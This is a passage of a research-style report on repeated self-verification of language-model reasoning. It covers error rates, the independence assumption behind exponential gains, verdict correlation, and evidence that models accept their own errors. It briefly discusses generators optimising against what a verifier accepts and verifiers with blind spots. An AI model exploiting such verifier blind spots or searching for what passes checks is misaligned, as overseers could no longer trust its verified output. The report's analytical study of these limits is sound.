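# Repeated self-verification of language-model reasoning: correlated errors and diminishing returns

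## What does it mean for a language model to check its own reasoning repeatedly?

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece (a token) at a time. It solves a mathematical problem by writing out a chain of steps that ends in an answer, and sometimes a step is wrong. One simple remedy, called self-verification, is to give the finished solution back to the same model, ask it to look for mistakes, and keep the solution only if it reports none. The check is easy to repeat five or even sixty-four times, keeping the solution only if every check reports no mistakes. If the checks erred independently, the share of wrong solutions that pass every check would shrink exponentially with the number of checks. But checks by one model often miss the same mistakes, and most of the research on how much repetition helps in that case dates from 2025 and 2026.

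Checking a model's reasoning once is an older practice than checking it repeatedly. *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2024) divided the field into generating reasoning steps, evaluating them and controlling how many to try. The evaluation could come from the model itself, an external program such as a code interpreter, or another model.

Their survey reprints a problem from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week, and 16 people share them equally. How many does each person eat? The answer is 6. Suppose a model writes this instead (the solution and the checks below are invented):

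1. A batch holds 12 cookies.
2. Four batches hold 4 × 12 = 48 cookies.
3. 48 ÷ 16 = 3, so each person eats 3.

Only step 1 is wrong; the other two follow correctly from it. The same model then receives the problem and the solution and checks them three times. The first check recomputes 4 × 12 and 48 ÷ 16, finds both results correct and accepts the solution. The second does the same in different words. The third rereads the problem, finds "two dozen" and rejects the solution. The first two checks both missed the error because they tested only the arithmetic, not the interpretation of the problem.

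### Verdicts and their errors

The *generator* is the model that writes the solution, and the *verifier* is whatever accepts or rejects it. A *pass* is one run of a verifier on one solution, ending in a verdict. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) write the two roles as functions, where a solver maps a problem x to a solution y and a verifier maps the pair (x, y) to 0 or 1. In self-verification, one model fills both roles. A pass can end in four ways, because the solution can be correct or incorrect and the verifier can accept or reject it.

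| | The pass accepts | The pass rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The solution is correct | correct acceptance, rate β | *false rejection*, rate 1 − β |
| The solution is wrong | *false acceptance*, rate α | correct rejection, rate 1 − α |

Each rate is a share of its own row, so α is the share of *wrong* solutions that the verifier accepts. Published percentages sometimes use a different denominator. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that a language-model verifier made 168 false acceptances and 81 false rejections on 500 items, or 33.6% and 16.2% of all items. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier noise, quotes the same percentages for the same benchmark simply as "false positives" and "false negatives". Reading 33.6% as α would understate α, because the wrong solutions were only part of the 500.

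Verifiers based on language models tend to accept responses, according to that synthesis, but not all of them do. One scoring model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), three models found fault with correct proofs more often than they made all other errors combined, while Llama 3.1 405B accepted 84% of the proofs it checked.

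Papers use "false positive" and "false negative" differently because they disagree about which class is "positive". Lu and colleagues treat correct solutions as the positive class, so a false positive is a wrong solution that the verifier accepts. In *FaithSieve* (2026), a system for grading proofs, the positive class is incorrect proofs, so a false positive is a *correct* proof that the system flags. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) also follows this second convention. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses the term in a third sense, for a solution with the right final answer but faulty steps. From here on, this report uses "false acceptance" and "false rejection", the terms of *Verification Mirage* (2026), because each has only one meaning.

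### Three practices that share a name

A model may recheck its reasoning before settling on an answer. Lu and colleagues searched model outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. In the preprint *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a *rethink*, which changes the strategy, from a *recheck*, which tests an earlier result. They used GPT-5 to label the steps of one model, Qwen3-8B, on four mathematics benchmarks. About 40–58% of its reflective steps were rechecks, and about 85–95% of those confirmed the earlier result. Most intermediate results are presumably right and should be confirmed, so this second figure does not measure how often rechecks miss errors. These rechecks do not give a separate verdict on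 a finished solution, and each one can rely on everything the model has already written.

The second practice alternates checking with revising. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) uses such a loop on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The model writes a solution and improves it once. A second prompt then tells the model to grade the solution step by step, listing critical errors and gaps in justification without fixing them. The model revises the solution using this list, and the loop starts again. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a model trained to write and grade proofs makes up to eight attempts, stopping early if it gives its own proof full marks.

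When a model revises its answer after each check, each check evaluates a different text, so the verdicts are not repeated measurements of the same thing. If the final answer is better, the improvement may come from the revision rather than the checking. The loop can also make answers worse overall. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), a loop with one self-check per round made more correct responses incorrect than incorrect responses correct.

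In the third practice, the verifier checks a fixed, finished solution several times, each time without access to the verdicts from other runs. Huang and Yang end their procedure this way, with five runs on the solution they are about to accept. Their pipeline solved five of the six 2025 problems with each of three models. The same models had scored between 21.4% and 38.1% in an independent evaluation that let each model pick the best of its own 32 attempts. That gain comes from the whole pipeline, so it doesn't show how much the final five runs contributed. The argument about independent errors applies to this third practice, where it makes sense to ask what a sixth run adds to the first five.

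*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) has a taxonomy that nearly matches. In *internal* scaling, the model decides how long to reason. In *sequential* scaling, each step builds on the last. In *parallel* scaling, the model generates many solutions, which are then combined. The best-known case of parallel scaling is self-consistency, which, as *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) summarises it, samples several solutions and returns the most frequent answer. Repeated verification differs from parallel scaling in this sense because the votes are verdicts on one answer.

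### What changes from pass to pass

Very little changes between one checking pass and the next. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. Two passes over the same solution use the same model and usually the same prompt, and they differ only because of these draws. Lu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Huang and Yang chose 0.1 for two of their models (the third, GPT-5, has no temperature setting), which probably made their five passes more alike than they would have been at 0.7. They did not measure this similarity, and they describe their verifier's reliability only from experience.

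A verifier's *per-solution acceptance rate* is the probability that a fresh run accepts a particular solution. Han (2026) builds on this quantity in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, a theoretical note by an independent researcher. Researchers can estimate the rate by running the verifier many times on the same solution. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) takes 64 verdicts per solution and uses the share of rejections as a score. The verifier accepted the cookie solution in two of three runs, which suggests a rate of about two thirds, but three runs are far too few for a reliable estimate.

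A model can find mistakes in its own text because checking differs from generating, even when the same model does both. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists some of the differences. The verifier can focus on one claim, and it may see several rival solutions whose disagreements point to likely errors. It may also look up a source or rerun a computation, and its prompt may include checks that people drew up from earlier failures. These advantages can make a first check useful, but a second check with the same prompt and material adds only random variation in the model's output.

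### From several verdicts to one decision

Suppose five passes on one solution return accept, accept, reject, accept, reject. The *all-accept rule* discards the solution, since one rejection is enough. The *majority rule* keeps it, three to two. The *any-accept rule* also keeps it, and would do so even with four rejections. If the per-solution acceptance rate is 0.6, five passes keep the solution with probability 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08 under all-accept, about 0.68 under majority and 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99 under any-accept.

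Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, report their results under all three rules, so a reader can see how far a conclusion depends on the choice of rule. Their verifier is a different model from their generators, so this is not self-verification. Shao and colleagues use different rules for different purposes. They grade proofs for their comparisons by the majority result of 8 or 32 checks, but their most compute-intensive search on a problem ends early only when a proof passes all 64 checks.

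### Precision and yield

Two numbers describe what a filter of this kind delivers. *Precision* is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and *yield* is the share of correct solutions that survive. If the generator is right with probability p, then after a single pass the yield is β and, by Bayes' rule as *Odds Law* (2026) writes it out,

precision = pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α).

*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) gives the counts needed to work this through for the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, each judging its own first solutions to the 500 problems in the MATH500 benchmark. The last three rows are calculated from those counts.

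| | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 295 | 385 |
| Correct solutions accepted | 266 | 385 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 70 of 205 | 100 of 115 |
| Share correct before the check | 59.0% | 77.0% |
| Precision | 79.2% | 79.4% |
| Yield | 90.2% | 100% |

The two verifiers have almost equal precision but behave very differently. The smaller model rejected two thirds of its wrong solutions, along with 29 correct ones. The larger model accepted nearly everything, and its precision is high mainly because more of its solutions were correct in the first place. Lu and colleagues define *verifier gain* as the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy. The gain is 20 points for the small model and a little over 2 for the large one.

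How much it matters to reject a correct solution depends on the task. When a system has to return one answer and can keep trying until something passes, Han notes that rejecting correct answers reduces throughput, not precision, because the generator writes another. Filtering training data is similar because more solutions are easy to generate, but a verifier that keeps rejecting one kind of correct solution (Han mentions valid but unidiomatic code) will remove that kind from the data. Someone who certifies a proof wants precision above all, which is the reason for the five clean passes or the 64. Yet if the generator finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts, a false rejection may lose the whole result. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* reverses this priority for scientific problems where people read every solution that passes. It first caps false rejection at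 a low level, then removes as many wrong solutions as it can, since a human reader can still catch a false acceptance but will never see a discarded discovery.

### Reference answers

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which solutions are correct. For the cookie problem, the benchmark stores the answer 6. A stored answer or label like this is called a *reference answer*, and it has two uses.

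A verifier can be given a reference answer. A simple program then compares the final answer with the reference and accepts it if they match, without judging the reasoning. This comparison can also be wrong. In one case from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, a rule-based checker that expected the fraction 448/15625 rejected the equivalent decimal, 0.028672. Any verifier given the correct answer of 6 would have rejected Beth's 3. Self-verification is of interest when no reference answer is available.

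Researchers also use the reference to score the verifier. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the verifier receives the problem and the proposed answer but not the reference, and the researchers then compare its verdict with the reference. The two uses can also overlap. Shao and colleagues' verifier works without reference solutions, but they trained it on proofs that mathematicians had scored, so it had already learned from a human standard.

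Comparing a solution with a stored final answer checks only its last line. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution that computes x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for |x|, so the final answer still matches the reference. Rejecting this solution is counted as a false rejection if the reference is the standard, but it is the right decision under Huang and Yang's prompt, which tells the verifier to flag correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning. The α and β of two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers mean the same thing by "correct". The reference itself may also be wrong, as it was for three questions that two language-model judges identified in *TinyV* (2025), in which case a verifier that accepts the true answer is counted as making an error.

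## Why were repeated checks expected to drive errors towards zero?

Multiplying a probability below one by itself shrinks it quickly, and the case for repeated checking rests on this. Take a solution with T steps and a verifier that reads every step on every pass. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Each step is wrong with probability ε.
2. One pass misses a wrong step with probability α. (Here α is a rate per wrong step, not per wrong solution.)
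3. All k passes miss the same wrong step with probability α^k.
4. Under the all-accept rule, a wrong solution gets through only if it contains a wrong step that all k passes missed.

A given step is therefore wrong and unnoticed with probability ε·α^k. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities (the *union bound*), so the probability that any error survives across the T steps is at most T·ε·α^k.

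Suppose a solution has T = 20 steps, each wrong with probability ε = 0.05, and one pass misses a fraction α = 0.3 of wrong steps. Since T·ε = 1, the cap after k passes is α^k, which is 0.3 after one pass, 0.09 after two and about 0.0024 after five. Each further pass cuts the cap by 70%, so about two more passes make it ten times smaller.

The figure of 0.0024 is a share of all solutions, including rejected ones, so the share of errors among accepted solutions is somewhat higher. If the steps go wrong independently, about 36% of solutions are entirely correct (0.95²⁰). If the verifier also never rejects a correct solution, at most 0.7% of the solutions it accepts are wrong. That would still be an excellent result for a verifier that misses three errors in ten on a single check.

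### Where the argument needs independence

The third line, where α becomes α^k, requires independence, because the probability that several events all occur equals the product of their probabilities only when the events are independent. The union bound does not require independence, and if wrong steps tend to occur together, it only overstates the risk.

If five passes each miss 30 of the same 100 wrong steps, and their misses are independent, about 0.24 steps on average escape all five. If every pass misses the same 30 steps, all 30 escape, and the last four passes catch nothing new. The misses could also be spread out so that no step escapes all five. The individual miss rates are consistent with all three cases, so they only place the joint miss probability between 0 and 0.3. The guaranteed upper bound after five passes is therefore T·ε·α = 0.3, the same as after one.

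A simulation in *VStress* (2026) tests how the benefit of repeated checks changes when their errors are related. It generates verdicts with an error rate of 0.35 and varies only how the errors depend on one another. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct items accepted and the share of wrong items rejected. A majority vote of five passes raises balanced accuracy by 0.11 over a single pass when the errors are independent, and by 0.05 when the passes share a cause of error in the prompt. When the simulation deliberately aligns the errors, the vote lowers balanced accuracy by 0.01. The verdicts are artificial and combined by majority vote, so the sizes of these effects don't carry over to any real verifier. But the single-pass error rate is the same in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

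"Independent" has two meanings here. Separate runs of a model are independent in the sense that no run receives another's verdict and the software makes fresh random draws for each. The product α^k requires something stronger: the second pass must catch 70% of the errors *that the first pass missed*. If a verifier misses the same 30 of 100 wrong steps on every run and catches the other 70, five separate runs together still miss 30%.

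Fresh draws produce α^k only if the verifier misses every wrong step at the same rate. If some errors are harder to detect than others, more of them survive than the formula predicts, as Han proves for checks of whole solutions. For repeated runs of one verifier, the true value is therefore between 0.0024, the best case, and 0.3.

### The same bound applied to correct solutions

The all-accept rule rejects a correct solution if any of the k passes rejects it. By the union bound, the probability of this is at most k(1 − β), again whether or not the passes are independent. The table uses the numbers above and assumes that a single pass rejects 5% of correct solutions.

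| Passes | Cap on surviving errors if misses are independent | Cap on surviving errors under any dependence | Cap on correct solutions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.0024 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.000006 | 0.3 | 0.50 |

When only the single-pass rates are known, adding passes does not improve the guaranteed limit on surviving errors, but it increases the possible loss of correct solutions. If each pass wrongly rejects 5% of correct solutions and these rejections are independent, five passes lose 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23 of them, close to the maximum of 0.25. If every pass rejects the same correct solutions, the loss stays at 0.05, so overlap between passes has the benefit of preserving more correct solutions.

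Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) give the usual reason for accepting this risk instead of taking a majority vote in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. Finding the error in a proof is the hard part, so any one pass may be unlikely to find it, and repetition gives more chances. They argue that false alarms are rare because a model normally gives sound reasons before it points to an error. Suppose each pass has a 30% chance of catching a particular error. With five independent passes, the all-accept rule lets the error through with probability 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17. The majority rule lets it through with probability 0.84, which is worse than the 0.7 for a single pass, because the passes that miss the error usually outvote those that catch it.

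### The Odds Law

In *Odds Law*, Hidayet Aksu gives the general form of the argument for whole solutions. It works with odds, the chance that a solution is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong. If the generator is right with probability p, the odds before any check are p/(1 − p). Dividing the two terms of the earlier precision formula, pβ by (1 − p)α, gives the odds after one acceptance:

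odds after one pass = p/(1 − p) × β/α.

An acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by β/α. A second acceptance multiplies them by β/α again, provided that the second pass has the same α and β on solutions that survived the first pass as on all solutions. This condition is called *conditional independence*, and it means that once we know whether a solution is correct, the verdict of one pass doesn't help predict the verdict of another. Under this assumption, the odds after k acceptances are p/(1 − p) × (β/α)^k.

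To reach reliability 1 − δ, the odds must be at least (1 − δ)/δ. Taking logarithms gives the number of passes:

k ≥ [ln((1 − δ)/δ) + ln((1 − p)/p)] / ln(β/α).

For small δ, the first term is close to ln(1/δ), so the number of passes grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% takes about as many passes as cutting it from 10% to 1%. If β/α is 1, acceptance is not evidence of correctness, so no number of passes helps.

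In Aksu's example, a solution is initially correct with probability p = 0.55. Each check accepts correct solutions with probability β = 0.8 and wrong ones with probability α = 0.2, so each acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by 4. Reliability rises to 0.830 after one pass, 0.951 after two and 0.9992 after five. Only a third of correct solutions survive five passes (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so the generator has to keep producing new ones. Even so, Aksu puts the total at a few dozen model calls, compared with about 1,400 to reach the same reliability by majority vote over solutions.

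The law's predictions depend heavily on β/α, as the two Llama 3.1 models from the earlier precision table show. The models had almost the same precision after one pass, but their single-pass ratios were about 2.64 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.15 for the 70-billion-parameter model. If the passes were conditionally independent, five would take the smaller model to 99.5% precision, while the larger would get only to 87% and would need 25 passes to reach 99%. The experiment did not include these additional passes, so the multi-pass figures are predictions from the law, not measurements.

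*Odds Law* also contains a version of the step-by-step argument. It considers a problem that splits into 121 subproblems, all of which must be solved correctly, with a target overall failure rate of 1%. By the union bound, it is enough to reduce each subproblem's error rate to 0.01/121, or about 0.00008, however the errors depend on one another. By the odds formula, which does assume independence, seven checks per subproblem are enough to reach that rate when β/α is 4.

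Three assumptions stand behind all these figures:

- The passes are conditionally independent of one another.
- The verifier's α applies to the mistakes that this particular generator makes, which in self-verification are the model's own.
- The generator is not searching for whatever the verifier will accept. If it is, α can rise until acceptance carries no information.

In *Odds Law*, Aksu describes independence as an idealization and warns that checks which re-read the same signal are redundant. The warning applies to self-verification, where every pass reads the same problem and the same solution. The theorem behind it is only that no series of checks can beat the best possible reading of the evidence. This is a weak limit for proofs, because the text of a proof normally settles whether the proof is right. The theorem does not cover how much a second imperfect reading adds to the first.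 Aksu works out the effect of shared errors on majority voting among solvers but not on stacked checks, and concedes that "a tight theory of partially correlated verifier cascades remains open." Han later supplied corrected formulas, which in one calculated example give a failure rate of 4.7% after five passes, about 20 times the rate predicted under independence.

Aksu's companion report, *Maestro Order* (2026), also contains no measurements of a real verifier that support the law's exponential rate. Aksu simulated a system of generators and verifiers and found reliabilities within 0.004 of the formula. But each simulated verifier accepts correct solutions with a fixed probability β and wrong ones with a fixed probability α, so the simulation builds in the law's main assumption and checks that the program implements the formula. Aksu states that the numbers are not measurements of a deployed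 model.

In the same report, Aksu advises using a judge with a different model, prompt or seed from the generator's, to keep their errors conditionally independent. But changing only the seed, the number that fixes a run's random draws, produces a new verdict from the same verifier. The probability of accepting each solution stays the same, so the verifier is no more likely to catch errors it rarely detects. Aksu does note that shared errors limit a panel of judges as they limit voting.

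### How three systems relied on repetition

Researchers were already using repeated checks in 2025, before Aksu wrote down the law. Huang and colleagues call parallel checking of the whole proof the current mainstream approach, and note that earlier work had not rigorously examined the method itself. Its users justify it in very different ways, as three of the systems already described show.

Wen and colleagues ran one verifier three times on each chain of reasoning and state the product formula in their appendix: for n independent attempts, the false-acceptance rate under the all-accept rule decays as pⁿ, where p is the rate for one attempt. They make the matching claim for false rejections under the any-accept rule. Both formulas are correct for independent attempts, though no single rule achieves both rates. Wen and colleagues assume that their own attempts were independent, but all three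 used the same model and prompt template, and the appendix includes no measurement of how often all three erred together.

The paper offers two pieces of evidence on whether the verifier's errors are independent. The verifier sometimes contradicted itself, so its attempts were not copies of each other, but this does not show that they were independent. The paper also reports that at least one of the three rules correctly classified each of the difficult cases examined by hand. When the verdicts are split, the any-accept and all-accept rules disagree, so one of them must be right. The claim can therefore fail only if all three passes are wrong together, and the paper reports no such case. This is mildly reassuring about overlap, but the cases were chosen for their difficulty rather than at random, so the result gives no error rate.

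Huang and Yang give no formula. They require five clean passes so that no issue slips through, and they expect, from experience rather than measurement, that if the verifier misses a critical error, a few more runs "would very likely catch it." This expectation requires the verifier to catch every serious error reasonably often, but its misses need not be independent across solutions. If the verifier has a 0.5 probability of accepting a particular wrong solution on each pass, that solution survives five passes only 3% of the time. At a probability of 0.95 it survives 77% of the time, and at 0.99 it survives 95% of the time. Five passes therefore catch most errors that the verifier overlooks by chance but few that it nearly always overlooks.

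The search in DeepSeekMath-V2 uses the most passes, 64 on each candidate proof, and Shao and colleagues describe success in all of them as "indicating high confidence in correctness." They state that more passes raise the chance of catching a real problem, and that a proof is more likely to be valid when extensive checking finds nothing. Both claims can hold even when passes overlap a great deal, and neither specifies how fast the error rate falls.

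If the passes were conditionally independent, even a verifier that missed 90% of wrong proofs on each pass would let only about 0.1% of them through all 64. So many passes make more sense as a defence against subtle errors, which is how Shao and colleagues present them. An error that the verifier catches in one run out of 20 would survive 64 passes about 4% of the time, and one that it catches in one run out of 100 would survive more than half the time.

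The search used by Shao and colleagues also casts doubt on the assumption that the generator is not looking for what the verifier accepts. In each of up to 16 rounds, the search takes the 64 best-scoring proofs, pairs each with eight of the verifier's analyses, favoring those that report problems, and produces 512 revised proofs. The revisions target the problems that the verifier reports, so errors it does not report are more likely to remain. Mathematicians who graded the highest-scoring proofs nevertheless found complete solutions to five of the six IMO 2025 problems and 11 of the 12 problems in the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Shao and colleagues report that the solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that on the unsolved ones the model typically identified the real flaws. These results support the system as a whole, but they cover a few dozen problems at most and do not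 show how often a wrong proof would pass all 64 checks.

Shao and colleagues also rely on repetition in training. In their last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced human graders. It runs "n independent verification analyses" on each proof, uses further passes to check any reported problem, and gives the proof the top label if no problem is confirmed. They report that, in quality checks, these labels agreed well with expert judgment. But a proof with an error that every pass misses gets the same top label as a sound proof, and the next verifier is then trained on that label.

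## Why do checks by the same model miss the same errors, and how strongly?

Two verifiers that each accept half of all wrong solutions can behave very differently on a second pass. An *even* verifier accepts every wrong solution with probability 0.5. An *uneven* verifier accepts half of the wrong solutions with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.05. Both verifiers give independent verdicts on any single solution, but across a set of solutions only the even verifier's verdicts are independent. When the uneven verifier accepts a wrong solution, that solution is probably one it nearly always accepts, so the probability that a second pass also accepts it rises from 0.5 to about 0.9.

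The shared errors show up only when many solutions are compared, so rerunning the uneven verifier a thousand times on one solution would not reveal them.

The *verdict correlation*, written ρ, puts a number on this. Let q be the per-solution acceptance rate and α its average over the wrong solutions. Two passes both accept a particular wrong solution with probability q². The average of q² over all wrong solutions exceeds α² by exactly the variance of q, and dividing this excess by the variance of a single verdict gives the correlation:

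ρ = Var(q) / (α(1 − α)).

The even verifier has the same q for every wrong solution, so its ρ is 0. For the uneven verifier, the variance of q is 0.45² = 0.2025, so ρ = 0.2025/0.25 = 0.81. If ρ were 1, the verifier would accept each wrong solution either always or never. A verifier's *blind spot* is the set of errors it accepts on every run or nearly every run.

A verifier can have a low ρ and still be poor at catching errors. The even verifier has a ρ of 0 because it is equally likely to miss every error, and a verifier that ignored the solution and tossed a coin would too. Since ρ measures how much the second pass repeats the first, it should be read together with α.

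Correct solutions have their own acceptance rates, so their ρ can differ from the ρ for incorrect solutions. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates the correlation between different models separately for items whose true state is "good" and items whose true state is "bad". Some highly correlated pairs, especially on questions of fact and truthfulness, depended on each other more in the bad state. A single ρ for all solutions would hide that difference.

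### The effective number of checks

Survey statisticians met this problem long ago, when they interviewed several people from one household and found that the answers resembled each other. Their remedy, known as Kish's formula, also works for verdicts. The average of n independent verdicts has 1/n of the variance of a single verdict. If every pair of verdicts has correlation ρ, the fraction is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n instead. The number of independent verdicts that would give the same variance is the *effective number of checks*:

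effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, reports a correlation of 0.53 in groups of eight. The effective number of independent verdicts, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), is then 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.70. As n grows, this number rises toward a limit of 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a million verdicts would be equivalent to fewer than 1.9 independent ones.

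| Passes | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.53 | ρ = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.54 | 1.31 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 2.27 | 1.60 | 1.18 |
| 8 | 4.71 | 2.58 | 1.70 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 8.77 | 3.22 | 1.86 | 1.23 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.33 | 1.89 | 1.23 |

The formula describes the variance of an average, so it is a fair guide to votes and averaged scores but a poor guide to the all-accept rule. A *stubborn* verifier, for example, might always accept 40.5% of wrong solutions, always reject another 40.5%, and accept each of the remaining 19% with probability 0.5 on each check. It has the same α (0.5) and ρ (0.81) as the uneven verifier. Yet if a solution must pass 64 checks, the uneven verifier accepts about 2% of wrong solutions and the stubborn one accepts 40.5%.

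*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general version for a group of models that answer the same questions. With three or more models, the rate at which they all fail together can change even when the individual error rates and all the pairwise correlations stay fixed. So ρ can show that repetition helps less than it seems to, but how well the all-accept rule works depends on how many wrong solutions have a q very close to 1.

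### Missing knowledge

The simplest reason for a high q is a gap in the model's knowledge. If a model miscopies 48 as 84, it will probably catch the slip on another reading. But if it has wrongly learned that 51 (3 × 17) is prime, it will write this in its solution and accept it when checking, and repeating the check won't supply the missing fact. A mixture of slips and knowledge gaps is enough to make a verifier uneven, so that it catches some errors more often than others.

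*Verification Mirage* tests how often checking reproduces the original error, using questions about medical images. Six vision-language models first answered the questions. The researchers then had each model answer the same question about the same image in a fresh context, without seeing its wrong answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer matched the old error or was compatible with it. The models were therefore not just deferring to an answer in front of them.

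A second intervention in that study replaced the image with a very similar one from the same dataset. After the swap, the verifier still accepted 70.4% of the correct answers and 66.4% of the wrong answers it had accepted before. If it had accepted the correct answers because of what the image showed, the swap should have reversed a larger share of those acceptances than of the false ones.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence for text. It tested 15 models (GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters), each as both generator and verifier, on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Models that solved more problems were generally also better at checking. This relation was roughly linear on problems of medium difficulty, absent on easy ones, and present on hard ones only above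 a threshold of ability.

This correlation across models would be expected if solving and checking draw on the same knowledge, but it can't show that a model fails to check the same problems it fails to solve. Zhou and colleagues cite a more direct result from Krumdick and colleagues (2025), who found that a model's performance as an evaluator differed significantly depending on whether it could answer the question itself.

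Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, consider the extreme case in which the judge's own answers serve as the answer key. This judge accepts a wrong answer exactly when it would have given the same one. In their multiple-choice data, each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself and underrate more accurate ones, since it marks correct answers as wrong on questions it gets wrong itself. A verifier that checks a solution by solving the problem again is in much the same position, and in self-verification it accepts a wrong answer when it repeats its own error.

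### Errors in a model's own text

A model may also miss an error despite having the knowledge to catch it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguishes this from a lack of knowledge. For each question, it places an identically worded error either in the model's own reply, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, which the model answers. The benchmark includes 286 trivial questions with a planted wrong answer, 1,313 grade-school problems with a planted reasoning error, and 448 model-written solutions that contained real mistakes. It measures whether the model reaches the right final answer despite the error.

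Across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning, success was on average 64.5% lower in relative terms when the error was in the model's own reply. Tsui also calls this shortfall a blind spot, but it is a difference between two conditions and does not mean that a model misses the error on every run. The main runs all used a temperature of 0, so they do not show how verdicts vary from run to run.

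The 64.5% is more relevant to why a model halfway through its own solution so often continues past a mistake than to how many errors repeated checks miss. It doesn't measure the share those checks miss, because a separate checking pass normally gives the model the solution in a new prompt, which resembles the condition in which Tsui's models did better. The gap between conditions also depends on the kind of model, and it was small or reversed in reasoning models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better with errors in its own reply on two of the three sets.

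Tsui traces the gap to training data. The typical example in ordinary instruction datasets contains no correction markers ("Wait", "However", "Hold on"), while the typical example in two large collections of reasoning traces contains 30 in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 such traces cut its gap by 76.0%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average gap by 89.3% without any training, so much of the gap came from these models not attempting corrections they were able to make.

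A smaller result in the same work is more relevant to repeated checks because it uses models' own errors, which planted errors may not resemble. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected in their answers, then presented them to the same models in user messages. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. The test can't show whether the models lacked the knowledge to catch the other 90% or so, or had it and didn't use it.

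That number is discouraging, but it doesn't translate directly into a false-acceptance rate of 90%, because Tsui counted a success when the model reached the right answer, and a verifier can reject a solution without being able to correct it. The user's message in Tsui's printed example also just states the wrong answer, without asking the model to look for mistakes.

### Preference for one's own wrong answers

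A model may accept many of its own errors because it accepts nearly everything, or because its errors would fool any verifier. *Verification Mirage* controls for both possibilities. Each of its six models judged wrong answers from all six on five medical datasets, with the same prompt and no indication of which model had written the answer. A regression then estimated how lenient each verifier was and how readily verifiers accepted each generator's errors, to isolate the additional effect of a model judging its own errors.

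All six models showed this effect. The odds of accepting a wrong answer rose by a factor of 2.32 for the least affected model and 8.53 for the most affected. If a verifier accepts half of comparable errors by other models, it would accept about 70% of its own errors at the lower factor and about 90% at the higher.

The direction of this effect probably carries over to written mathematics, but its size probably doesn't. The models were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, and they accepted 71.0% of wrong answers on average. *Verification Mirage* found that false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on its medical questions than on general ones in each of five models. This is plausibly because a verifier checking which lung a shadow is on has to look at the scan again, which is the original task. In a written solution, the verifier can recompute the steps one at a time.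 In the counts given earlier, Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 34% of its own wrong solutions on MATH500.

However, comparing a model's own errors with errors it did not make does not depend on images. The model judges whether an answer looks right with the same weights that made the answer likely when it wrote it. The design would transfer easily to mathematical solutions, and the result would be useful.

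The own-error effect shows that α is higher for a model's own errors than a test on other models' errors would suggest. It doesn't measure ρ, because the odds ratios don't show whether the model would accept the same errors again on another run. If the effect raised q by the same amount for every error, extra passes would still help.

### Stronger generators and subtler errors

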